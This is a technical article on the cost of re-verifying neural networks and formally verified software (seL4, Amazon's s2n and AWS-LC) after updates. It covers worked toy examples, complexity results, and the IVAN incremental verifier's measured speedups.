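# Re-verification costs for AI systems that are frequently retrained and updated

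## What a verification result covers and what an update does to it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computation to establish that a system meets a precise requirement on every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers have formally verified an operating-system kernel and a C compiler, and for about a decade researchers have been verifying neural networks, mostly small ones.

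A proof covers only one version, though. Developers of AI systems retrain their networks, fine-tune them on new data and compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and programmers and AI agents keep editing the code around them. After any such change (an *update*), the old proof applies to a version that is no longer running. Re-verification means proving the requirement again for the new version. This can take almost no work, or more than the first proof did, depending on what the update changed and how the first proof worked.

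### What the proof is about

The requirement is the *specification*, or *property*. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, write it in essence as

$$\forall x \in G:\ P(f_\theta(x)),$$

where $G$ is a set of inputs and $P$ is a condition on the output. The usual example is *local robustness*: $G$ contains every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some given image, and $P$ requires that the correct label still gets the highest score. Note that $\theta$ is part of the statement. Change one weight and the statement concerns a different function.

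Finding a property worth proving is itself hard. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if somebody could, the network would probably be unnecessary. People can write down robustness, some forms of fairness, and rules from the application. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Its engineers formulated nine properties, one of which is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call the general problem of specifying a network "at most partially solved".

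The proof of the seL4 kernel applies to a single file, the C source after the preprocessor has applied one particular set of configuration options. Anna's post on the project's forum, *Which code is verified?*, suggests checking whether an edit matters by regenerating that file and seeing whether it changed. In a January 2015 message to the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein pointed to another file that names the kernel revision to which the proof currently refers. The proof does not cover boot code or the lowest-level machine interface, which it explicitly assumes to be correct. In more than fifteen years, seL4 has had no functional defect in its verified code, but it has had small defects in every class of unverified code around it. Recompilation also counts as an update. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that extends to the binary for only one board, so users of the other boards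 have to trust the compiler.

The limits of a verification result are less clear for neural networks. Verifiers read a network in an exchange format called ONNX, and most reason about real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic or small integers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this the implementation gap. It is a practical problem, and they cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for floating-point inputs violating a real-number guarantee. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, which ONNX does not fix, and a graphics processor's library may switch between several convolution algorithms. Strictly speaking, a new runtime library is therefore an update even if every weight stays the same. The organisers of the field's annual competition check submitted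 counterexamples on one fixed version of the runtime, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, concede that numerical details may still change the classification of cases very close to the boundary.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input and two hidden units,

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

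where a ReLU, the most common kind of network unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The property is $f(x) \ge 0$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The first version has $w = 1$.

The simplest method computes a range for each unit separately. On $[0,1]$, the first unit outputs between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination gives $2 \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 0.5 = -0.5$, so the method guarantees only that $f(x) \ge -0.5$. This bound is too weak to prove the property. It doesn't refute the property either, because the worst combination needs $x = 0$ for the first unit and $x = 1$ for the second. The method ignores that both units receive the same $x$.

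We can now split the range at 0.5. On the left half, the second unit is off, so $f(x) = 2x \ge 0$. On the right half, the first unit outputs at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so $f(x) \ge 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Together, these two calculations are a complete proof. The two intervals are its certificate, which lets anyone redo the calculations without having to find the split.

When training changes $w$, only the right half needs a new calculation, because the result for the left half holds for any $w$. The lower bound on the right half is $1 - w/2$.

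| $w$ | Lower bound on [0, 1] | Lower bound on [0.5, 1] | $f(1)$ | Old proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (the original) |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | still checks |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | fails, property true |
| 5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | fails, property false |

With $w = 1.5$ the same split works. With $w = 3$ the property still holds, but that split no longer proves it. A further split at 0.75 completes the proof, because the bound on $[0.5, 0.75]$ is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ and the bound on $[0.75, 1]$ is $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$, which is just enough. With $w = 5$ no split can prove the property, since $f(1) = 2 - 2.5 = -0.5$.

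After an update, the old proof may still check, it may fail even though the property holds, or the property may be false. A failed check alone does not show whether the property holds. The right-hand bound is negative for both $w = 3$ and $w = 5$, so someone has to search further to find out.

The search can also become long. The old certificate works up to $w = 2$, and the property holds up to $w = 4$. With the best cuts, a proof by intervals needs three pieces at $w = 3$, six at $w = 3.9$ and nine at $w = 3.99$. At exactly $w = 4$ the property still holds, but no finite number of intervals proves it. Bosman and colleagues note that running times for real networks also tend to become prohibitive near the decision boundary.

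A better bounding method changes the picture entirely. On $[0,1]$ the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ never rises above the straight line $0.5x$. Therefore $f(x) \ge 2x - 0.5wx = (2 - w/2)\,x$, which is non-negative for every $w$ up to 4. This proof needs no split at all, and the same argument goes through after every update that leaves the property true. So how easily a proof breaks is partly a fact about the proof. (The toy flatters the method. In a network with many layers, straight-line bounds are usually loose as well.)

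### How verifiers find such proofs

Both calculations above are forms of *bound propagation*, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that are guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce. The refined versions use linear expressions in the input instead of plain intervals. The ranges become wider than necessary at the ReLUs. If a unit's input range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is linear over that range and the calculation adds no error. If the range straddles zero, the method has to bound the ReLU with straight lines. The region between those lines includes values the unit can't produce, and this excess grows as it passes through later layers.

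A verifier that stops at this point is *incomplete*. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classifies the standard methods (interval bounds and the linear method CROWN) as incomplete. These methods prove the property if the bounds are tight enough and otherwise return "unknown". They are fast and never certify a false property.

A *complete* verifier always decides the property if it has enough time, and the usual way to build one is *branch and bound*. When the bounds fail to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes the bounds again for each. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways of splitting: cut the input range, as in the example, or take a unit whose sign is undecided and treat "on" and "off" separately. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues,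 2023) explains that each failed bound yields a candidate counterexample. If the network violates the property at that input, the search ends. If the candidate appeared only because the bounds were loose, the verifier splits again. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and a linear-programming analysis gives exact bounds, so the procedure must end. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the bounds prove the property at every leaf.

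The search tree for a network with $n$ ReLUs may have $2^n$ leaves. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to keep the tree small. The 2026 competition winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and handles many cases at once on a graphics processor. But each competition task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and even a complete verifier can run out of time without an answer. After an update, a verifier may therefore time out on a property it previously proved in a minute, even if the property is still true.

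The certificate for a true property is the verifier's whole search tree, whereas a false property needs only a violating input that anyone can run through the network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that store a vector of numbers at every leaf, which shows a checker how to add up the linear constraints to get a contradiction. Such a record is useful because verifiers are complicated programs that may have bugs and rounding errors, and a checker can be much simpler. But the records get extremely large. The paper's best method for discarding unused steps shrank proofs by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88%, and added 7–20% to the verifier's running time. The constraints contain the network's weights, so after an update the checker has to do all the sums again.

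### Why the worst case is bad

Finding a violation in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. That means two things: a violation, if there is one, has a short witness that a computer can check quickly, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this feature. No general algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP. (Proving that there is no violation is the mirror-image problem, coNP-complete.)

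Katz and colleagues first stated the result, and Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the proof. Their witness is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The hard part is therefore choosing among the on/off patterns, and if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time too.

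For the other direction they translate 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses, into a network. The obstacle is that a network's inputs are real numbers and logical variables are 0 or 1. Two ReLUs get around it: the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac12 - x\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12$$

equals zero exactly when $x$ is 0 or 1, so a condition on this output forces the input to behave like a logical variable. Further small groups of units then compute the clauses. One layer of ReLUs turns out to be enough for hardness.

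A small input space does not help either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with a single input in $[0,1]$, and layers at most four units wide, ever outputs zero. The example above has the same input range but less depth. The survey part of *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) includes two further results. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found that verification is PSPACE-complete for the arithmetic a computer actually performs, with specifications about individual bits. The class PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. Soltanalian obtained a hardness result for networks with a little random noise added to every weight, so the hard cases are not limited to a few unusual settings of the weights.

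In the worst case, therefore, an old proof does not help with re-verification at all. Suppose the property $f(x) \ge 0$ is hard to verify for a network $f$, and the network's output is multiplied by a weight $c$. When $c = 0$, the output is always zero and the property has a one-line proof. If an update sets $c$ to 1, the verifier faces the full hard problem, and the previous proof is no help. Any saving from reuse depends on real updates being milder than this, and only measurements can show whether they are mild enough.

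### How much of the network an update changes

The effect of an update depends on how many layers change and by how much. The example changes only the output weight $w$, which corresponds in practice to *last-layer fine-tuning*, where the developer freezes everything except the final layer. All ranges computed for earlier layers remain valid, as the ranges $[0,1]$ and $[0,0.5]$ of the two hidden units did throughout the example. Even this confined kind of retraining produces all three outcomes.

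*Quantization* stores the weights with fewer bits, commonly as 8-bit integers. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed networks, treats it as changing the parameters but not the structure. Quantization typically changes weights in every layer by small amounts. It can also require a different verification tool, because integer networks need a different encoding from the real-valued one that mainstream verifiers use. *Pruning* deletes connections or whole units, and *MUC-G4* assumes that the remaining parameters stay the same. Pruning the second unit of the example sets $w$ to 0, and it is easy to check that the old proof still holds. The assumption fails when developers retrain after pruning, as they often do.

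*Full fine-tuning* continues training with every weight free to change, but it may change few of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in one model 72% of the parameters never received an update, and that updates to another 8% cancelled out. This sparsity may not help much with reusing proofs, because the remaining 20% were scattered across nearly all of the weight matrices, and a bound computed through every layer would depend on changed weights in almost every one.

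*Retraining from scratch* changes even which unit plays which role. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs computed nearly the same thing by a measure that ignores how a layer arranges its units, with similarities of 0.88 to 0.99. But when the activations were compared unit by unit, their median similarity was about zero. Runs that shared a starting point scored 0.82 to 0.96 on the unit-by-unit measure. A stored instruction such as "split on unit 17" therefore probably still refers to a unit with much the same role after fine-tuning, but it refers to an arbitrary unit after retraining from scratch.

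The main difference between re-verifying programs and re-verifying neural networks is that program edits are mostly local. Ugare and colleagues observe that a typical commit changes a small part of a big program, while most network updates change the weights of one or many layers. When Bosman and colleagues write robustness as a list of constraints for a solver, enlarging the radius $\varepsilon$ is also a local change, altering only the line that bounds the input. New weights alter the constraints that describe the layers, which make up the vast majority of the encoding.

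### An account of the cost

For a system that goes through $n$ updates, the total cost of keeping a property proved is

$$C = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (S_i + K_i + R_i).$$

$C_0$ is the first proof. For update $i$, $S_i$ is the search for a new proof or the repair of the old one, $K_i$ is the checking, and $R_i$ is the revision of the specification. In the example, the update to $w = 1.5$ requires only $K$. The update to $w = 3$ requires a check that fails, a search that finds the split at 0.75, and a second check. The update to $w = 5$ requires a search that ends at $x = 1$. The developers must then either change the network, which starts another update, or decide that the specification was too strict and revise it, which adds $R$. Incremental verifiers and AI agents that repair proofs are both mainly meant to reduce $S$.

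$R$ is easy to overlook because it can arise without any change to the network. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) discusses self-driving cars, where monitoring keeps turning up inputs outside the set that the engineers verified. The set then has to grow, and the old result does not cover the added inputs. Likewise, in the example with $w = 3$, the property holds on $[0,1]$ but is false on $[0,2]$, since $f(2) = 4 - 4.5 = -0.5$.

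As updates accumulate, $C_0$ matters less relative to the average cost per update, so a system that changes every week needs low-cost re-verification far more than a low-cost first proof. For networks, $S$ and $K$ are mostly machine time. For software verified with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a written proof, $S$ has mostly been a lot of specialists' time. Verifying seL4 still takes more time than developing it, which is why the kernel runs on more platforms than its proofs cover.

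## What proof maintenance has cost in verified software

The seL4 team completed the kernel's correctness proof in July 2009 and has kept it valid through later changes to the kernel. The team published how much working time several of these changes took. Those figures are direct evidence about $S$, the cost of finding or repairing a proof, when people do the repairs.

### The first proof of seL4

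seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and passes messages between programs. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years, for about 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself. The team expected that a second kernel of the same kind would need only six.

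The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each system call does, a detailed design in the programming language Haskell, and the C code. For each neighbouring pair, the team proved *refinement*, which means the more detailed description does only what the more abstract one allows. Relating the design to the specification took eight person-years, and relating the C code to the design took less than three.

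About 80% of those eight person-years went into *invariants*, statements that hold before and after every system call. seL4 has more than 150 of them. A simple one is that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. A more awkward one is that if a reply capability (a token that lets a program answer a waiting thread) exists, the thread must be waiting for a reply.

Every invariant has to survive every operation, so a kernel with $m$ operations and $k$ invariants needs roughly $m \times k$ small proofs. A new operation adds $k$ of them. A new invariant adds $m$, and most of these concern code that nobody edited. (This is a simplification. Many of the small proofs are trivial, and the invariants depend on one another.)

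### What changes to the kernel cost

| Change to seL4 | The code change | Re-verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day's work | 2–3 days |
| System call that batches existing calls | 1 day's work | under 1 person-week |
| Fast path for common messages | a substantial optimisation | 5 person-months |
| New scheduling method | many small edits | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
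| Interrupts, page tables, address spaces | 12% of the design changed, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

For local, low-level edits, the number of lines changed is a fair guide to the proof effort. The team made such edits repeatedly and found that the effort was always low and roughly proportional to the size of the change.

For the big changes, the amount of code changed is a poor guide to re-verification effort. The changes for interrupts, page tables and address spaces together modified or added code equal to about half of the existing design, and re-verification took about 32% as much effort as all proofs up to then. The change for reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying it took 17% of the original effort, which is at least five times as much per line.

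The invariants explain most of this gap. The kernel creates a reply capability when a thread receives a message, and deletes it after one use. Creating or deleting a capability is safe only under a long list of conditions, and the team had to prove those conditions on many new code paths. Where a condition turned out to be false, the engineers had to write special-case proofs, or change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The larger feature, by contrast, needed only minor adjustments to existing invariants, though it added many new ones. The scheduler change also fits this explanation, since it broke a few invariants and introduced a global one requiring that every thread in the ready queue be runnable.

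Still, the team did not publish how many invariants each change touched, so the figures can't show that effort rises in step with that number. The fast path in the table doesn't fit the explanation at all. This optimisation doesn't change the kernel's visible behaviour, and it took five person-months largely because the engineer first had to extend the verification framework.

Gerwin Klein (2015), one of the kernel's verifiers, called predicting the effort needed for a re-proof "a bit of a black art". He wrote that many cases are easy to predict, but that a change to something central might invalidate much of the proof.

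He added that the team tries to pick changes that suit the way seL4 works. New features outside its plans need outside funding, and experimental ones may stay on an unverified branch for a long time. The published figures therefore come from changes that somebody judged worth verifying, and an arbitrary sequence of edits would probably take more work to verify. The team has also passed up some speed improvements for this reason. Around 2014, the verified fast path took 227 processor cycles to deliver a message, compared with 188 for the best unverified version.

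Verification also saves some maintenance work, because a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, a frequent reason to edit unverified software.

### Breakages that came from the proof itself

Klein and Kolanski (2021) report in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* that the seL4 proof had grown from 200,000 lines to a million. Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, describes proofs for three processor architectures and a fourth in progress. In *Adapting to demand*, seL4's proof engineers explain that they once wrote new proofs about a fairly stable system, but now mostly adapt existing proofs to rapid and sometimes radical changes.

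Even small changes have broken proofs. Moving seL4 to a new circuit board often means changing memory addresses and a few other constants, which broke the proofs because they depended on fixed numbers for one board in the specification. According to Klein (2023), in *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs*, an update for a new board took between a few days and a few weeks. Maintaining the proofs afterwards was a bigger problem. Each board had its own version of the proofs, a single check of one version took more than six hours, and engineers had to fix many copies when something broke.

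Klein's remedy was to find conditions that the constants must meet, such as suitable alignment of a base address, and prove once that all values meeting them are safe. The build then only has to check the conditions. In his abstract for the seL4 Summit (2025), Klein reports that the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new port needed no proof engineer. The straight-line bound in the hand-worked network example, which holds for every $w$ up to 4, is the same kind of proof.

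Rob Sison's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) describes a similar experience with time protection, which stops programs from leaking information through timing. A new approach to verifying one aspect of it removed the main cause of many breakages in the existing proofs. So part of seL4's maintenance work came from how people had written the proofs, and better proofs could reduce it, though not for every port. According to Ryan Barry's abstract for the same meeting, 64-bit Arm introduced objects whose contents may stay in physical registers when the kernel switches between programs, and the security proofs needed new techniques to handle them.

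### Proofs that run on every code change

Amazon's s2n is an open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Its developers change it continually, so a proof that needed a specialist after each edit would have been useless to them. Earlier attempts to verify s2n failed in practice, either because they required too much work from developers when the code changed or because the automatic tools did not scale.

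The version that succeeded uses a tool called SAW, which runs the C code on symbols instead of concrete inputs. This turns each function into a logical formula, and an automatic solver checks that the formula agrees with a specification. Since November 2016, Amazon's build system has run these proofs alongside the ordinary tests whenever somebody proposes a change. In roughly the first year, it ran them 956 times, and people had to update them three times, finishing each update before the code review was over.

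The figure of three in 956 makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since many of those runs involved no change to the verified code. It is also low because edits inside a function usually need no change to the proof script, as the solver redoes the proof. People have to step in mainly when an edit changes a function's arguments or the data structures it uses. The usual repair is to add the new field to the script and the specification. One of s2n's data structures has around 50 fields, so the engineers designed the scripts to tolerate new fields that don't affect the verified computation.

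The engineers also accepted a weaker guarantee, for example when verifying HMAC, the part that authenticates messages. SAW unrolls loops, so one check covers one message size, and messages can be up to 16 kilobytes long. Checking every size after each edit would take too long, so the engineers chose six message sizes and three key sizes for each of six hash functions. These are enough to exercise every branch of the code, and the whole run takes about ten minutes. The engineers acknowledge that this falls short of a full proof. The proof also assumes that the hash functions are correct.

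The first proofs took about three months each for HMAC and the random-number generator, and eight months for the protocol's opening handshake. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill write in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the proofs in their work for Amazon generally need careful design at the start, but can often run again automatically after the code changes.

AWS-LC, a second Amazon library, needed proof fixes at a higher rate. It contains cryptographic code in C and heavily optimised assembly language, and all the proofs, which take 30 minutes to run, must pass before a change goes in. Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, reports around 16 proof fixes against 616 proposed changes in 2023, or about one in 38. The two libraries' rates are not strictly comparable, because one counts runs and the other counts proposed changes. Optimisation probably adds to the work in AWS-LC, since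 Peng notes that each optimisation needs some proof effort and solvers can't handle all of them without guidance.

### Why most changes were cheap

In both projects, engineers could change one part and leave most of the proof alone because the parts had their own specifications. When SAW reaches a call to another function, it can use that function's specification in place of its code. Similarly, in seL4, the proof that programs can't modify data without authorisation refers only to the abstract specification, and refinement extends the result to the C code. This proof took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimated to be a tenth of the effort of proving it directly on the code. An optimisation that doesn't change the abstract specification can't invalidate this proof.

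This protection doesn't apply when a change alters the specification. Before proving that programs can't read data without authorisation, the team had to make the abstract specification deterministic by settling some choices it had left open. Revising it and updating the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as much as the 20.4 for the new proofs. Klein and Kolanski warn more generally that a change can take a lot of work if it breaks an abstraction or an interface, and they give multicore support as an example of a feature that is hard to abstract.

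Automation also helped, because an edit to the code left no written argument out of date. A SAW script states what should be true and leaves the solver to find the proof. People wrote most of the steps in the seL4 proof, and a step may refer to one particular definition. Klein and Kolanski recommend referring to a named collection of rules instead, so that the same step still works when a constant changes. In 2021 they judged that full automation was not yet available for proofs like theirs.

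Both kinds of saving depend on interfaces that rarely change, so s2n's engineers concentrated their manual proof work on the most stable part of the system, the HMAC standard. The standard dates from 2002, and its one revision did not alter what the algorithm does. The engineers used a proof assistant to show that the algorithm is secure, which took a good deal of manual work, and they rerun that proof only if the specification changes. They rely on the solver for the C code, which changes all the time.

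### What carries over to a trained network

Modular specifications work poorly for neural networks. After an edit to a program, a verifier can keep the proofs of all the functions that the edit didn't touch, but fine-tuning or quantization may change every layer of a network. Even if some layers stayed the same, the verifier would have no specifications for them, because people specify only what the whole network must do.

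Unlike invariants, the ranges that a verifier computes inside a network can change without indicating a fault. In the hand-worked example, the first hidden unit outputs values between 0 and 1. If training raised its input weight from 1 to 1.1, the range would become 0 to 1.1, and no engineer would try to restore the old one. In seL4, a blocked thread in the ready queue is a bug, whatever else has changed. A broken invariant also helps an engineer find the problem, whereas a lower bound that has become negative at a network's output doesn't identify the responsible layer.

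An update to every weight need not destroy the whole proof. Suppose a ReLU network has 20 layers and no constant terms, and an update makes every weight 1% larger in absolute value. The outputs grow by a factor of $1.01^{20} \approx 1.22$, and every stored range is out of date. But each unit is on or off for exactly the same inputs as before, and each image gets the same label. If the old proof of local robustness split the problem into cases, the same cases still prove it. Real updates are not this uniform, but the example shows that the number of changed weights can overstate the proof work as badly as the number of changed lines understated it for reply capabilities.

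The other two advantages carry over much better. Fine-tuning and quantization usually leave the architecture, input format and specification unchanged. They resemble changes to s2n's function bodies that kept the interfaces the same, which seldom required manual work on the proof. Adding a class to a classifier does change the interface, because the correct label must then outscore one more alternative. The verifier also finds its proof by automatic search, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand. Ugare and colleagues point out that the record of a search over ReLU cases refers to units of the architecture, not to weights, so a verifier can try the same cases on the new version.

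Person-years, the unit used for seL4, are the wrong unit for neural networks because a network verifier's machine time has no useful upper limit. Checking seL4's proof takes hours, but the checker only follows steps that somebody has already written. s2n's solver has to search, but it works on small functions, with input sizes that the engineers chose to fit the time available. A complete network verifier has to search through the behaviour of the whole network, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

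Failed software proofs and network verifier timeouts also require different work. When an s2n proof fails, the solver can produce a counterexample, which an engineer traces through the code and specification to find the mismatch. When a network verifier runs out of time, there is neither a counterexample nor a proof script to repair. The developers can allow more time, try another verifier, retrain the network or settle for a weaker property.

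## Reusing the search tree of the previous version's proof

Fine-tuning and quantization usually don't change a network's architecture, so a verifier can try the case splits that worked for the old version on the new one. Ugare and colleagues' tool IVAN does this by changing where an ordinary branch-and-bound verifier starts its search and which units it prioritizes for splitting. The verifier still recomputes every bound from the new weights.

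### What IVAN saves

IVAN records the tree of splits that the verifier makes while working on the original network. Each split gives a node two children, one with the chosen ReLU on and one with it off. In the finished proof, the bound was good enough at the leaves but not at the inner nodes.

Every branch of the tree has a label such as "the input to unit 17 is negative". The label refers to a position in the architecture and not to any weights, so it makes sense for any network with the same architecture, though the images that satisfy it may change with the weights. IVAN also stores the lower bound from each node. These bounds depend on the old weights, and IVAN uses them only to identify which splits were worth making.

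The cut at 0.5 in the hand-worked network was effectively a split of this kind, because the second hidden unit is off below 0.5 and on above it.

### From nine bounding calls to three

The paper's example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs ($r_1$ to $r_4$). The property to verify is that the output is at least −14. On the original version, the first bound falls short by 7, so the verifier splits $r_1$. After three more splits, the bounds prove the property in every case, and the tree has nine nodes, five of them leaves.

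An update now changes several weights. A search from scratch on the new version happens to build the same tree, which takes nine bounding calls, one per node. IVAN can instead start at the five leaves, and it needs only five calls because all five bounds pass. It skips the four inner nodes, where the bound was too weak last time and would probably be too weak again.

This step, called *reuse*, saves just under half of the calls if the new version needs the same tree, because a binary tree with $L$ leaves has $2L-1$ nodes. It can save more only if a smaller tree is enough.

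The verifier chooses its splits by a heuristic, a quick estimate of which unit will help most, and the estimate is often wrong. After the first proof, however, IVAN can look up how much each split really helped. The improvement from splitting unit $r$ at node $n$ is

$$I(n,r) = \min\big(LB(n^+) - LB(n),\ LB(n^-) - LB(n)\big),$$

where $LB$ is the lower bound at a node and $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the two children. The formula takes the minimum because the verifier has to prove both cases. If a split lifts the bound from −7 to −1 on one side but only to −6.9 on the other, the improvement is 0.1, and the harder side is almost as hard as the original problem.

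IVAN averages this number over all nodes where the verifier split $r$. It then mixes the average, $H_{obs}(r)$, with the usual estimate $H(n,r)$:

$$H_\Delta(n,r) = \alpha\,H(n,r) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(H_{obs}(r) - \theta\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the usual estimate, and units whose splits helped by less than $\theta$ move down the ranking. *Reordering* means searching from scratch with the new ranking. In the example, it takes five bounding calls and two splits. The penalty for bad splits matters a lot, since reordering alone gave no speedup with $\theta = 0$ on the network used to test different values of these constants.

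Reuse conflicts with reordering, because a search that starts from the old leaves keeps the old splits. IVAN combines the two by *pruning* the old tree. It goes down from the root and removes every split whose improvement was no more than $\theta$. It replaces each removed split with one child's subtree and discards the other child's. It keeps the child whose bound was closer to the parent's, on the reasoning that splits that worked there will probably also work for the parent.

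In the example, the split on $r_1$ was poor. It had two leaves on one side and three on the other. IVAN removes the split and keeps the side with three leaves as the whole tree. All three bounds pass, so the new version needs three bounding calls and no splits.

### Why a badly fitting tree cannot produce a false proof

Pruning discarded the subtree that dealt with the inputs for which $r_1$ is on. The three remaining leaves now cover those inputs too, because they no longer assume anything about $r_1$.

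The input to a unit is either negative or at least zero, whatever the weights are. The leaves of any tree that splits units into these two cases therefore cover every input in the specification, even if the tree came from an unrelated network with the same architecture. If bounds computed from the new weights prove the property at every leaf, the new network satisfies it.

If the bound fails at some leaf, the search continues from there as in ordinary branch and bound, and it must end for the same reason. A bad tree can make the search much slower without changing the answer. Reuse lowers the search cost $S$, but the checking cost $K$ remains because the verifier still has to compute a bound at every leaf.

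### How far the last layer may move

For updates to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues prove how large a change the old tree can tolerate. Write the property as $C^\top Y \ge 0$, where $Y$ is the network's output and $C$ is a fixed vector, and suppose that the update adds a matrix $E$ to the last layer's weights. If the old tree proved the property for the old version, it also proves it for the new one whenever

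$$\|E\|_F \le \frac{|LB|}{\|C\|_2\,\eta}.$$

Here $\|E\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. $LB$ is the smallest lower bound on $C^\top Y$ at any leaf, which is the margin in the tightest case of the old proof. $\|C\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $C$, and $\eta$ is the maximum length of the last layer's input vector, according to the verifier's ranges.

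The idea of the proof is simple. If a vector $v$ enters the last layer, the update shifts the layer's output by $Ev$, which has length at most $\|E\|_F\,\eta$. This shifts $C^\top Y$ by at most $\|C\|_2\,\|E\|_F\,\eta$. If that is no more than the old margin, $C^\top Y$ is still non-negative. (The full proof also handles a ReLU after the last layer.)

Suppose the property compares the correct label with one rival, so $C = (1,-1)$ and $\|C\|_2 = \sqrt2$. With $LB = 0.6$ and $\eta = 10$, the limit is $0.6/(1.414 \times 10) \approx 0.042$.

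That is a small number for a whole matrix. A last layer with 256 inputs and 10 outputs has 2,560 weights, so if all of them change by the same amount, each may change by about 0.0008. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to 8 bits typically produces a matrix $E$ with norm around 0.11, which is over the limit. Rounding to 16 bits produces a norm of about 0.0004, far below it. (Real quantization changes every layer, so this only gives a feel for the sizes.)

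The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an update that exceeds the limit may still be harmless. In the hand-worked network, the limit is zero because the output at $x = 0$ is exactly 0, which leaves the old proof no margin there. Yet the old split works for every $w$ up to 2. A single leaf with a narrow margin sets the limit for the whole tree, and narrow margins are probably common because a verifier stops splitting as soon as the bound passes.

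When an update stays within the limit, the theorem implies that the property holds for the new version, so strictly speaking even the bounding calls at the leaves are unnecessary. The paper leaves changes to earlier layers for future work.

### Measured speedups

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on updates to every layer. They used five image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The networks have 300 to 9,508 neurons. For each image classifier, they took 56 to 100 local robustness properties, verified the original network, rounded its weights to 16 or 8 bits, and verified the rounded network both from scratch and with IVAN.

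The speedup is the total time from scratch divided by the total time with IVAN, counting only the properties that the ordinary verifier could solve. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower. The last three columns show the average speedup over 100 properties in a separate stress test, where every weight was randomly changed by 2%, 5% or 10%.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
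| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

After 16-bit quantization, re-verification was 1.87 to 4.43 times as fast as starting over. After 8-bit quantization, which changes the weights more, it was 1.25 to 2.02 times as fast. IVAN also solved up to four additional properties per setting within the time limit, and never ran out of time on a property that the ordinary verifier proved.

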